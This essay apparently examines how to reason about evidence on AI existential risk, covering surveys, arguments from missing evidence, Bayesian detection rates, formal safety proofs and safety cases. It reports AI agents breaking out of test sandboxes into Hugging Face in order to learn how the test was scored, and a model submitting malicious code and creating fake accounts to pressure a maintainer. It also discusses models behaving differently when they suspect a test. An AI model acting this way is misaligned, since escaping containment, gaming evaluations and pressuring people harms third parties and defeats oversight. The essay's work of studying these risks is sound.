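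The 1,321 answers are not independent, because the researchers share teachers, papers and news. Most of the later answers therefore add very little to the first few. If all the answers were independent and each had a ratio of just 1.1, the combined ratio would be a number with 55 digits, and nobody could reasonably doubt the catastrophe. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the survey's question to 241 models from 33 developers. Most of these answers also add very little, because language models learn from what people write, and much of what people write about this question is other people's estimates.

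The survey's wording also matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median dates moved by more than 69 years when the question was about "full automation of labor" instead of machines that could do most human jobs. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part because the question about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Grace replied, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that it was still important to know whether most researchers considered the risk a concern. Both seem right, since the survey is decent evidence of what researchers worry about but much poorer evidence of the size of the risk.

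The survey is evidence for the claim that AI risk deserves attention, and against MIRI's near-certainty of catastrophe. At least half the respondents put the risk of extinction at 5% or lower, so they think it unlikely but too probable to ignore. If a catastrophe were almost bound to happen, more experts would presumably have noticed.

Higher estimates are easy to find. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, reportedly at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or slowdown. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%. But people who attend an event about extinction are not a representative sample, and reporters quote individuals partly because their numbers are striking.

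Other surveys measure milder outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. A financial loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic, so this result is not necessarily worse than the 2023 one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

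The incident is strong evidence for some claims, including that present AI agents can do serious unauthorised things together and that a leading developer can fail to contain them. Shapiro wrote in 2025 that there were no signs of AI becoming more dangerous, and nobody could say that now. The incident also weakens Andreessen's comparison with the toaster, because the agents didn't need to be alive or hate anyone to act as they did. They were trying to pass a test, and other people's computers were an obstacle to that.

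The evidence that AI will kill everyone is much weaker, because the agents' break-in to another company's computers bears on only part of the argument. Suppose someone had thought there was a 40% chance that advanced AI would be hard to control, and a 10% chance of extinction if it was. Ignoring other routes to extinction, her total was 4%. Suppose also that such a break-in was three times as likely if AI is hard to control as if it isn't. Her odds that AI is hard to control rise from 2:3 to 2:1, or 67%, and her total rises to 6.7%. Even if the break-in had made her certain that AI is hard to control, the total would have been only 10%. The rest depends on what uncontrolled AI could do, and the break-in is little evidence of that.

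The factor of three is debatable. The careless set-up that Melanie Mitchell described is a reason to lower it. But Hendrix reports that by October, agents from Anthropic and Meta had also intruded on outside systems, which is a reason to raise it, since one company's blunder can't explain all the intrusions. The incidents are not fully independent, though, because the three companies build their agents in similar ways.

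Critics can point out that people discovered the break-in, investigated it and published the results, which is roughly what Richards and colleagues meant by a checkpoint. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report had concluded earlier in the year that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, and nothing in the incident contradicts that. But a checkpoint is supposed to change what people do next. The critics' confidence will have been justified if companies respond to such warnings by building better containment, while a string of similar break-ins with little change in between would count against it.

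### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

These calculations depend on probabilities that someone has to supply. Hinton, whose own estimates appear in most lists, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor develop this doubt into an argument by considering three ways to estimate a risk. Insurers can use records of past car accidents, but no set of past cases is close enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but no comparable theory predicts what a superintelligence would do. The third way is personal judgement, and they see no good reason for governments to trust it here.

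Forecasters with excellent records don't solve the problem, because they earned those records on questions about elections and wars, where the probabilities are seldom tiny. Suppose one forecaster gives a certain kind of disaster a 1% chance at each opportunity, another gives it 0.1%, and none happens in a hundred separate opportunities. The chance of that result is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is, so it favours the second by a ratio of only about 2.5. Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored against even one such disaster, because nobody would survive to do it.

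Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these estimates are imprecise. A government that would ban a technology at a 3% risk but permit it at 1% can't use them to decide. For example, if a hesitant pessimist gives each of the four escapes on Cappelen and colleagues' list between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, the risk of destruction is between about 32% and 81%.

However, the unreliability of the estimates doesn't show that the risk is low. A figure of 0.01% is as hard to support as one of 10%, and the advice not to worry depends on the lower figure. A minister who rejects all the numbers will still rely on a private sense of the odds that no one else can check. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That is sensible, but the range has to exclude some estimates. If it included MIRI's near-certainty of catastrophe, transparency rules and better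 defences against hacking would not qualify, because MIRI considers them hopelessly inadequate.

Part of the problem can also be tested, because forecasters can be scored on the steps that would lead to extinction, though not on extinction itself. For example, they can predict whether agents will again break out of a sealed test within the year, or whether a company will catch them before they reach anyone else's computers. A pessimist who puts the risk at 10%, or an optimist who puts it at 0.01%, would need to explain that estimate if they kept getting those questions wrong.

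## Judging what missing evidence shows

People who argue about AI risk often argue from missing evidence. AI has caused no catastrophe and a new model has passed its safety tests, so one side concludes that there is little to fear. Nobody has proved that a superintelligence would be safe, so the other side concludes that it would be dangerous. Both are arguments from ignorance, which conclude that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false.

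Logic textbooks usually list arguing from missing evidence as a fallacy. In *Arguments from Ignorance*, Walton (1995) uses the Salem witch trials to show how badly such arguments can go wrong, since the accused could hardly prove that they were not witches. But he also thinks that people argue this way properly every day.

### When silence is a reason

*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) borrows an everyday example from Walton. If the timetable for the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle does not mention Hatfield, a passenger can conclude that the train does not stop there. *On Arguments from Ignorance* (Hinton, 2018) quotes the general pattern of such arguments: if the claim were true, we would know it; we do not know it; so it is false.

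In practice, missing evidence counts against a claim when two conditions are met. Somebody must have searched, and the search would probably have found something if there had been anything to find. A thorough FBI investigation that turns up nothing against a suspect meets both. A scholar who reads all of Aristotle's surviving works without finding a word on some subject meets only the first, because Aristotle may have discussed it in one of his many lost works. If nobody has checked a drug for side effects, the lack of reported side effects meets neither.

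The same conditions apply when someone argues that a claim is true because nobody has refuted it. Hahn and colleagues imagine the organiser of a staff picnic saying that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If everyone has replied, Smith must be coming, but if nobody has replied yet, we have learned nothing about him. Similarly, the lack of a proof that superintelligence would be safe is evidence of danger only if a safe design would probably have come with a proof by now. Nobody has a settled method for producing such proofs, so even a safe design would probably lack one.

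The missing proof could still be a good reason not to build the system. Walton counted similar advice, to assume that a gun is loaded unless you know it is unloaded, as an argument from ignorance. Hinton objects that we infer only that the gun *might* be loaded, and then act cautiously. He seems right, and the advice belongs with practical burdens of proof, not epistemic ones. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues more broadly that some arguments from ignorance are good even when the truth would not have come to light.

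*Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) contrasts Walton with van Eemeren and Grootendorst, who count every argument from ignorance as a fallacy. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because van Eemeren and Grootendorst have in mind a discussion in which one person fails to defend a claim and the other declares that the opposite must be true. That is always a mistake, but the passenger at the station consulted a good source instead.

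### How much a clean result counts

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is a popular reply to these arguments. Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets, and Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used it in 2002 about weapons that UN inspectors had failed to find in Iraq. Stephens (2011) shows in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* that the motto is usually false. If bear tracks are more likely when a bear has visited than when none has, then looking for tracks and finding none must make a visit at least slightly less likely, though his argument does not establish how much less.

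For that we need the probabilistic account that Oaksford and Hahn (2004) gave in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*. They hold that the textbook fallacies are weak arguments of a legitimate kind. (They and others have also tested how convincing people find such arguments.) The calculation uses three numbers:

- *p* is the prior probability that the danger is present.
- *d* is the detection rate, the probability that the search raises an alarm if the danger is present.
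- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the probability that it raises an alarm if the danger is absent.

After a search that raises no alarm,

probability of danger = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The top of the fraction covers the dangers that the search missed, and the bottom covers all clean results. For example, if 200 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, *p* is 0.2. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate passes 760 of the 800 safe systems. If it detects 90% of the dangerous ones, it also passes 20 of those, so a system that passes has a 20 in 780 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.6%. If it detects only 20%, it passes 160 dangerous systems, and the chance is 160 in 920, or about 17%.

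| Detection rate | Chance of danger after a clean result | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% | 82% |
| 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, the test raises an alarm equally often for safe and dangerous systems, so its result doesn't change the probability of danger. The test in the row above misses most dangers but seldom raises a false alarm. An alarm from it therefore raises the probability from 20% to 50%, while a clean result lowers it only to 17%. A critic who dismisses such a test because it would miss most problems has a good reason to ignore its clean results, but not its alarms.

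Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' real computer systems. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts, and when staff came across them in August 2026, they found a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

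We can trust the second absence of evidence more than the first, partly because the search was wider. It also found the four cases Anthropic already knew about, which was a rough check on its detection rate. But all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the check is weaker evidence that the search would have found a different kind of incident.

### No catastrophe so far

The negative result people cite most often is that AI has caused no catastrophe. This is strong evidence that the systems already deployed do not tend to cause catastrophes in ordinary use, because huge numbers of people have used chatbots for years and we would very probably have noticed. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because a few years without a catastrophe would be likely even if one were coming.

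The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence about much more capable systems. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that superintelligence, once built, would escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Even if it would, the chance that today's weaker systems would already have caused one might be only 1%, because they lack the ability. With *d* at 1% and no false alarms, the absence of a catastrophe lowers the estimate from 20% to 19.8%.

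An optimist can answer that future systems will resemble present ones, so good behaviour now is a sign of good behaviour later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) makes a similar argument about successive models, citing experience with earlier ones as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. It also lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The inference is reasonable from one model to a slightly better one, but extending it to a system that could outwit its developers requires an argument that nothing important changes along the way.

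Signs of danger can also appear without a catastrophe, so counting only catastrophes misses some of the evidence. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm but still calls the incident serious.

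### Models that suspect a test

Stephens describes a case in which the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is true. If a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying in the cabin, clean snow is no evidence either way about bears. Good behaviour in a test could be similarly uninformative if an AI model recognised the test and behaved better because of it. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

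AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

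The 96% figure is alarming, but a model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and it can believe so and still behave as usual. The effect of this awareness depends on how often it changes what a dangerous model does. Suppose the test from the first row of the table, which detects 90% of dangerous models, is run on a dangerous model that suspects a test in 96% of runs. If the model hides whenever it suspects a test, it sets off the alarm in only 5% of those runs, the same rate as a safe model. The overall detection rate for a single run falls to about 8%, and a clean result lowers the probability of danger only from 20% to 19.4%. If the model hides in only a quarter of the runs in which it suspects a test, the detection rate is about 70%, and a clean result lowers the probability to 7.4%.

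*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes a model's awareness of being tested from its *evaluation invariance*, which is how far it behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Evaluation invariance is the important number, and outsiders do not have it. Anthropic examined transcripts of its own behavioural tests of Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal states. It judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little in the company's published assessment about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. A model that suspects a test might behave well to pass it, or might behave badly because it thinks nobody real can get hurt.

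The second possibility is plausible. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the July test and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people when the researchers asked it directly. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

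That advice discounts a model's good behaviour under test and counts its bad behaviour, but the table shows why this need not be unfair. If a test would miss most dangerous models, failing it can still be strong evidence of danger, even though passing it is weak evidence of safety. The testers should still allow for false alarms, because a model that attacked only when it had very good reason to think its target was fake would be less worrying than Mythos 5.

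Evaluation awareness doesn't show that a well-behaved model is secretly dangerous. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Someone who attributes every clean result to test awareness makes the danger impossible to disprove. A fair way to settle the question would be to compare how the same model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't, although a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

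### A trial with 153 novices

In 2025, several AI developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested for that kind of help in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

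The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

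Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. So AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter, made no difference, or multiplied it by more than two and a half. "No significant effect" means only that the data are consistent with no effect, and the same data can also be consistent with a large one.

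The trial turned out to be less sensitive than its designers had planned, because the tasks were so hard. They had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed and 40% of the AI group. With so few successes, Hong and colleagues calculate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. These are detection rates, so they can go straight into the formula. Someone who had thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or did nothing, and who then heard only that the result was not significant, should still give the doubling about a 40% chance. For a tripling the figure is about 22%. (The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against both, since the AI group did slightly worse.)

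Other results suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

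A critic can cite this trial against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots made novices ten times as likely to succeed, but not to claim that AI gives novices no help, and still less to claim this about later models or more skilled people. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. People who warn about AI and biology predicted that help from AI would matter in the laboratory, and they have to concede that both groups in the largest trial so far rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

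### Cowen, Alexander and radical uncertainty

Sometimes nobody can search for the missing evidence. In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, *Marginal Revolution*, that the long-run effects of AI are radically uncertain. He wrote that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil-fuel era foresaw what would follow, and that nobody can foresee what AI will bring. He granted that AI might destroy humanity, but called this a "distant possibility", like every other specific future. He also distrusted the reasoning that leads people to expect it. He thought destruction is easier to describe than the gradual emergence of a new order, so people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future. In his view, societies have generally gained by going ahead with such technologies, and we should do so again.

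Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, "it'll be fine". He asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, and nobody would find that reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, with killing us as only one of them, would not make the risk one in a hundred, because the possibilities need not be equally likely.

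Alexander also criticizes the rule that anything without proof has no chance of happening. Early in the coronavirus outbreak, he recalls, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people, but nobody had yet studied the question. In the formula's terms, the detection rate was close to zero, so the lack of evidence should not have changed anyone's estimate.

Alexander's summary is not quite fair to Cowen, who did give a reason for going ahead, which was that earlier radical technologies turned out well on the whole. That is an argument from a reference class, so it needs a reason to think AI is comparable to them. Cowen is also right that people find it easier to imagine a disaster than a gradual recovery, and anyone who reached a high estimate of the risk by imagining disasters should lower it somewhat.

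But if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can foresee that they will be good, so radical uncertainty counts against very low estimates of the risk as well as very high ones. Alexander says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. That goes too far, because the probability then depends on how we divide up the future. "AI kills everyone" gets 50% if the alternative is "it doesn't", and a third if the alternatives are "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little". Alexander's objection to counting the aliens' possible motives applies here too. His 33% estimate for AI comes from what he thinks he knows about it, and he has to defend it on those grounds.

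Cowen's argument works better as advice about what to do. If long-range forecasts are worthless, we have to decide some other way, and a habit of allowing new technology has served many countries well. But anyone who offers this advice has the practical burden of explaining why the habit should cover a technology that might leave no one to correct the mistake.

### Warnings that came to nothing

Alexander also thinks that past false alarms about AI models show very little about later models. He is responding to people who say that AI researchers raised the alarm about one generation of models, then the next, and were wrong each time. Suppose a doctor fears that a new drug is poisonous at some unknown dose. If the patient takes a small dose and then a slightly larger one without harm, that does not show that any amount is safe. Likewise, people who expected Fidel Castro to die in a particular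 year were wrong many times, but their mistakes did not show that he would never die.

He is right about claims of this form. A harmless small dose is good evidence against the claim that this dose is dangerous, but not against the claim that some dose is. But we already knew that Castro was mortal, because everybody is, whereas people disagree about whether sufficiently capable AI is dangerous. A defender of the warnings therefore cannot assume that it is in order to excuse them.

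Repeated false alarms also lower our trust in the method that produced them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five new models a 30% chance of causing a disaster, a sceptic gives each 1%, and no disaster happens. The chance of five releases without a disaster is about 17% if the forecaster is right and 95% if the sceptic is. A listener who had trusted them equally should now give the forecaster's method only about a 15% chance of being the better one, and should discount her forecast for the sixth model. If she had said 2% each time, the same record would have barely reduced the listener's trust in her method.

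How much a failed warning counts against someone therefore depends on what they predicted. A researcher who said that a model *might* be dangerous and asked for tests before its release was not wrong just because the tests found nothing. It is also unfair to blame each person who shares a worry for the mistakes of all the others. But a campaigner who has confidently predicted the danger five times, moving the date each time, should explain what went wrong with the earlier forecasts and what would persuade her to stop making them. The same goes for a sceptic who keeps predicting that AI progress is about to stall.

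Losing trust in someone who warns of a danger returns us to what we would have thought without her warning. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast gives us little reason to think the kitchen is on fire, and no reason to think it can't catch fire.

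## Judging a claim that an AI system is safe

A developer asked to prove that an AI system is safe may answer that nobody can prove a negative. In *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), the philosopher Steven Hales calls that saying false. He points out that the saying is itself a negative, so proving it would refute it.

### Negatives that people prove

Mathematicians routinely prove negatives, such as that there is no largest prime number. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, no prime on the list divides the result, so the list must have left out at least one prime. Outside mathematics, a complete search can establish a negative. Someone who empties the fridge and finds no milk has shown that there was none in it.

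Hales also gives this argument: if unicorns had existed, there would be evidence of them in the fossil record; there is none; so unicorns never existed. A critic can question either premise, as with any argument. Hales grants that evidence from experience never makes a conclusion certain, whether the conclusion is negative or positive. "All swans are white" is a positive claim, and it looked well supported until people found black swans in Australia.

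In *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*, Tom Standage (2011), an editor at *The Economist*, defends the saying that you can't prove a negative. He complains that people keep demanding that a technology be "proven to do no harm", which he thinks is as impossible as proving that there are no black swans. The difficulty is real, but it comes from how much the claim covers, not from its being negative. "This toaster hurt nobody in this kitchen this morning" is also a negative claim, and anyone who was there can confirm it. "This toaster will never hurt anybody" covers every future use by every owner, and nobody can check them all.

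### Why each side calls the other untestable

People who call an AI system safe often make a universal claim (a claim about every case), while people who warn about AI often make an existence claim (a claim that at least one case exists).

| Claim | One catastrophe would... | Many years without one would... |
|---|---|---|
| "This system will never cause a catastrophe." | refute it | support it without proving it |
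| "Some future AI will cause a catastrophe." | prove it | count against it without refuting it |

Each side can therefore complain that the other's claim can't be disproved or can't be proved. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the first complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence. But they say that a prediction about future AI is credible only if it follows from a well-supported theory, and that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable".

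One argument compares today's friendly chatbots to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares had already given a reason to treat chatbots differently, since developers trained them over and over to sound friendly. That training is a fair reason to discount what a chatbot says about itself, but it counts less against what millions of people have seen chatbots do.

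Barnett and colleagues' charge that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is untestable is hard to reconcile with another of their arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by existing models, including blackmail and flattery, and say that their theory of "alien drives" predicts them. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and flattery are very human, so the list fits a theory of "human drives" better. If the evidence can favour one theory over the other, then the "alien drives" theory is testable, and the complaint should be that it fits the evidence poorly.

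Optimists can fit bad news into their theory just as easily. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safe the way cars and planes did, as developers release versions, find faults and fix them. Whenever a model misbehaves, they can say developers have found another fault to fix, so only a disaster that nobody could correct would plainly refute them.

The claim "some AI will cause a catastrophe before 2040" has a date, so it can be proved wrong, but not until then. The two sides therefore need to find something they disagree about now, such as whether safety measures last. Yudkowsky and Soares think methods that work on weak AI will fail once AI is strong enough to resist them. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and in which developers keep learning. A pessimist could predict that safeguards built for one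 generation of models will fail more often on the next, and an optimist could predict that they will keep working with modest repairs. Researchers could test these predictions by trying the old safeguards on each new generation.

If a pessimist holds that nothing we see before superintelligence could count against her claim, she cannot cite today's misbehaviour in its favour, because if misbehaviour supported the claim, good behaviour would count against it. Her claim might still be true. An optimist who treats every incident as a useful lesson has the same problem.

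### What a mathematical proof could cover

The proof about primes covers infinitely many numbers in a few lines. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) ask when a proof could do the same for the safety of a computer program. In logic, a Σ₁ ("sigma-one") statement is a claim that at least one thing passes a check that a computer can always finish, and a Π₁ ("pi-one") statement is a claim that everything passes such a check.

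The check runs a program on one input for a fixed number of steps and reports whether it has broken a stated rule, such as "never leave the sandbox" (the sealed environment in which developers test a model). A program is unsafe if some input makes it break the rule after some number of steps. This is a Σ₁ statement, so a single successful attack proves it. The claim that a program is safe means that no input ever makes it break the rule, however long it runs. Because this is a Π₁ statement, no number of passed tests can prove it.

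No procedure can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. Kang and Kim derive this from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose we had a perfect safety checker. For any program M, we could write a second program that harmlessly simulates M, then breaks the safety rule if M ever stops. The second program is unsafe exactly when M stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether any given M stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

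Even a highly capable AI that searches for attacks is still subject to this result. Kang and Kim prove that any automatic search that eventually gives up will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs. If it wrongly cleared only finitely many, someone could list them in a table, and the search combined with the table would be a perfect checker, which cannot exist.

People can still prove that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that starts at 0 and keeps adding 2 will never reach an odd number. We know this without watching it forever, because 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. Logicians call a property that every step preserves an *invariant*. Engineers have used the same kind of reasoning to verify the core of an operating system.

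A real computer has limited memory, so in principle someone could check every state it can be in. This is impractical because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some safe programs also cannot be proved safe in a given mathematical theory. Kang and Kim therefore advise engineers to make a system that will contain AI agents provably safe by design, instead of building it and hoping to find a proof later.

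Even a valid proof would show that the running system is safe only under four conditions:

1. The software that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs.
2. The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent.
3. The formal rule captures what people mean by "safe".
4. The mathematical model matches the system that is actually running.

The first condition can fail. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, had to fix several bugs that could have let it accept invalid proofs. The fourth condition would have failed in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's testers had treated one component of the sandbox as a way to download software, but it could do more. Kang and Kim point out that a proof about the testers' model of the sandbox would have been valid, and the agents would still have got out.

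The third condition looks like the hardest to meet for catastrophes in general. "Nothing leaves the sandbox" can be written as a formal rule, but nobody knows how to write "humanity stays in control of its future" in a form that a computer could check.

Yampolskiy wants developers to show that their AI is safe whatever it learns, but he has also argued that nobody could fully verify a superintelligence, partly because every checker would need a checker too, without end. Kang and Kim accept that the chain never ends, since the first two conditions are themselves Π₁ statements. But they think a proof still helps, because it replaces a new and untested claim about one system with claims that every proof in the same theory relies on and that mathematicians have studied for a century.

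Turing's theorem does not establish the kind of impossibility Yampolskiy has in mind either. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied it to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. The theorem shows that no single method can decide every case, but developers need a proof only for the system they mean to build.

Yampolskiy's case is stronger when he asks about everything an AI might learn. Developers can look for an invariant in code that people wrote line by line, but a trained neural network consists of billions of numbers whose roles nobody fully understands. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect formal proof to be difficult for such networks, since engineers have long doubted that it is practical even for simpler software. Nobody knows how to prove that the models companies are now training are safe, though this does not show that such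 a proof is impossible.

### Thirty million clean runs

Kang and Kim call a system that has passed every test but has no proof "a lucky guesser at best", because they define assurance as all-or-nothing. But a system that has run a million times without failing deserves more confidence than one that has run ten times without failing, and we can use statistics to estimate how much more.

Suppose that each run fails with probability *p*, and that the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, we can ask which *p* would give such a record only 5% of the time:

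(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

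Huw Price suggested the accident rate of commercial flights, roughly 1 in 10 million, as a crude limit on acceptable risk from AI. To support a rate that low, a developer would need about 30 million runs without a failure. A single failure in those runs would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 6 million.

If each run took a minute, a thousand computers could finish that many in three weeks. But a low failure rate per run can still mean many failures. If people used the system a billion times a day, a rate of 1 in 10 million would produce a hundred failures daily. That might be tolerable if the failures were wrong answers, but not if they were deaths.

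More seriously, AI does not fit the assumptions. Runs are independent only if each gives the system a fresh chance to fail. Suppose the 30 million runs cover only 3,000 different situations, and the system nearly always does the same thing each time a situation repeats. The developer then has about 3,000 useful runs, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. Running more copies of the model adds little, because they all share the same flaws.

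The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same. A burglar who studies a lock may open it even if it has resisted 30 million random keys, and people who want to misuse an AI system choose their requests deliberately. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently outside it, and tests of today's models are weak evidence about much more capable ones.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why engineers in older industries can rely on past results more than AI developers can. An aircraft control system has a precise specification and predictable parts, and once engineers have validated it, their conclusions largely hold until the design changes. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, and its behaviour can change with the wording of a request or with further training. A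 business that builds a product on another company's model may not control when that model changes.

The clean runs are still good evidence about the same model doing similar work for similar users. A developer who limits the claim to those conditions can use the rule of three with some confidence.

### What a safety case claims

Engineers in dangerous industries write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They seldom try to prove that something will never happen. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

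Lee and colleagues explain that a safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The writer usually divides the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. For an AI model, the main claim might be: "For the next six months, while our own staff use this model with these tools and this monitoring, the chance that it causes more than $1 billion of damage is below 1 in 10,000."

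That sentence specifies which system it is about, who will use it, for how long, what counts as harm and how much risk remains. A critic can attack any of those details, but has much less to examine in "Our AI is safe." The specific claim also expires when the six months are over or the model changes, and the developer then has to make the case again.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

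In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned *scheming*, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The company did not try to show that the model had good goals. It argued that the model lacked the abilities to do severe harm in secret:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to have at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
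2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

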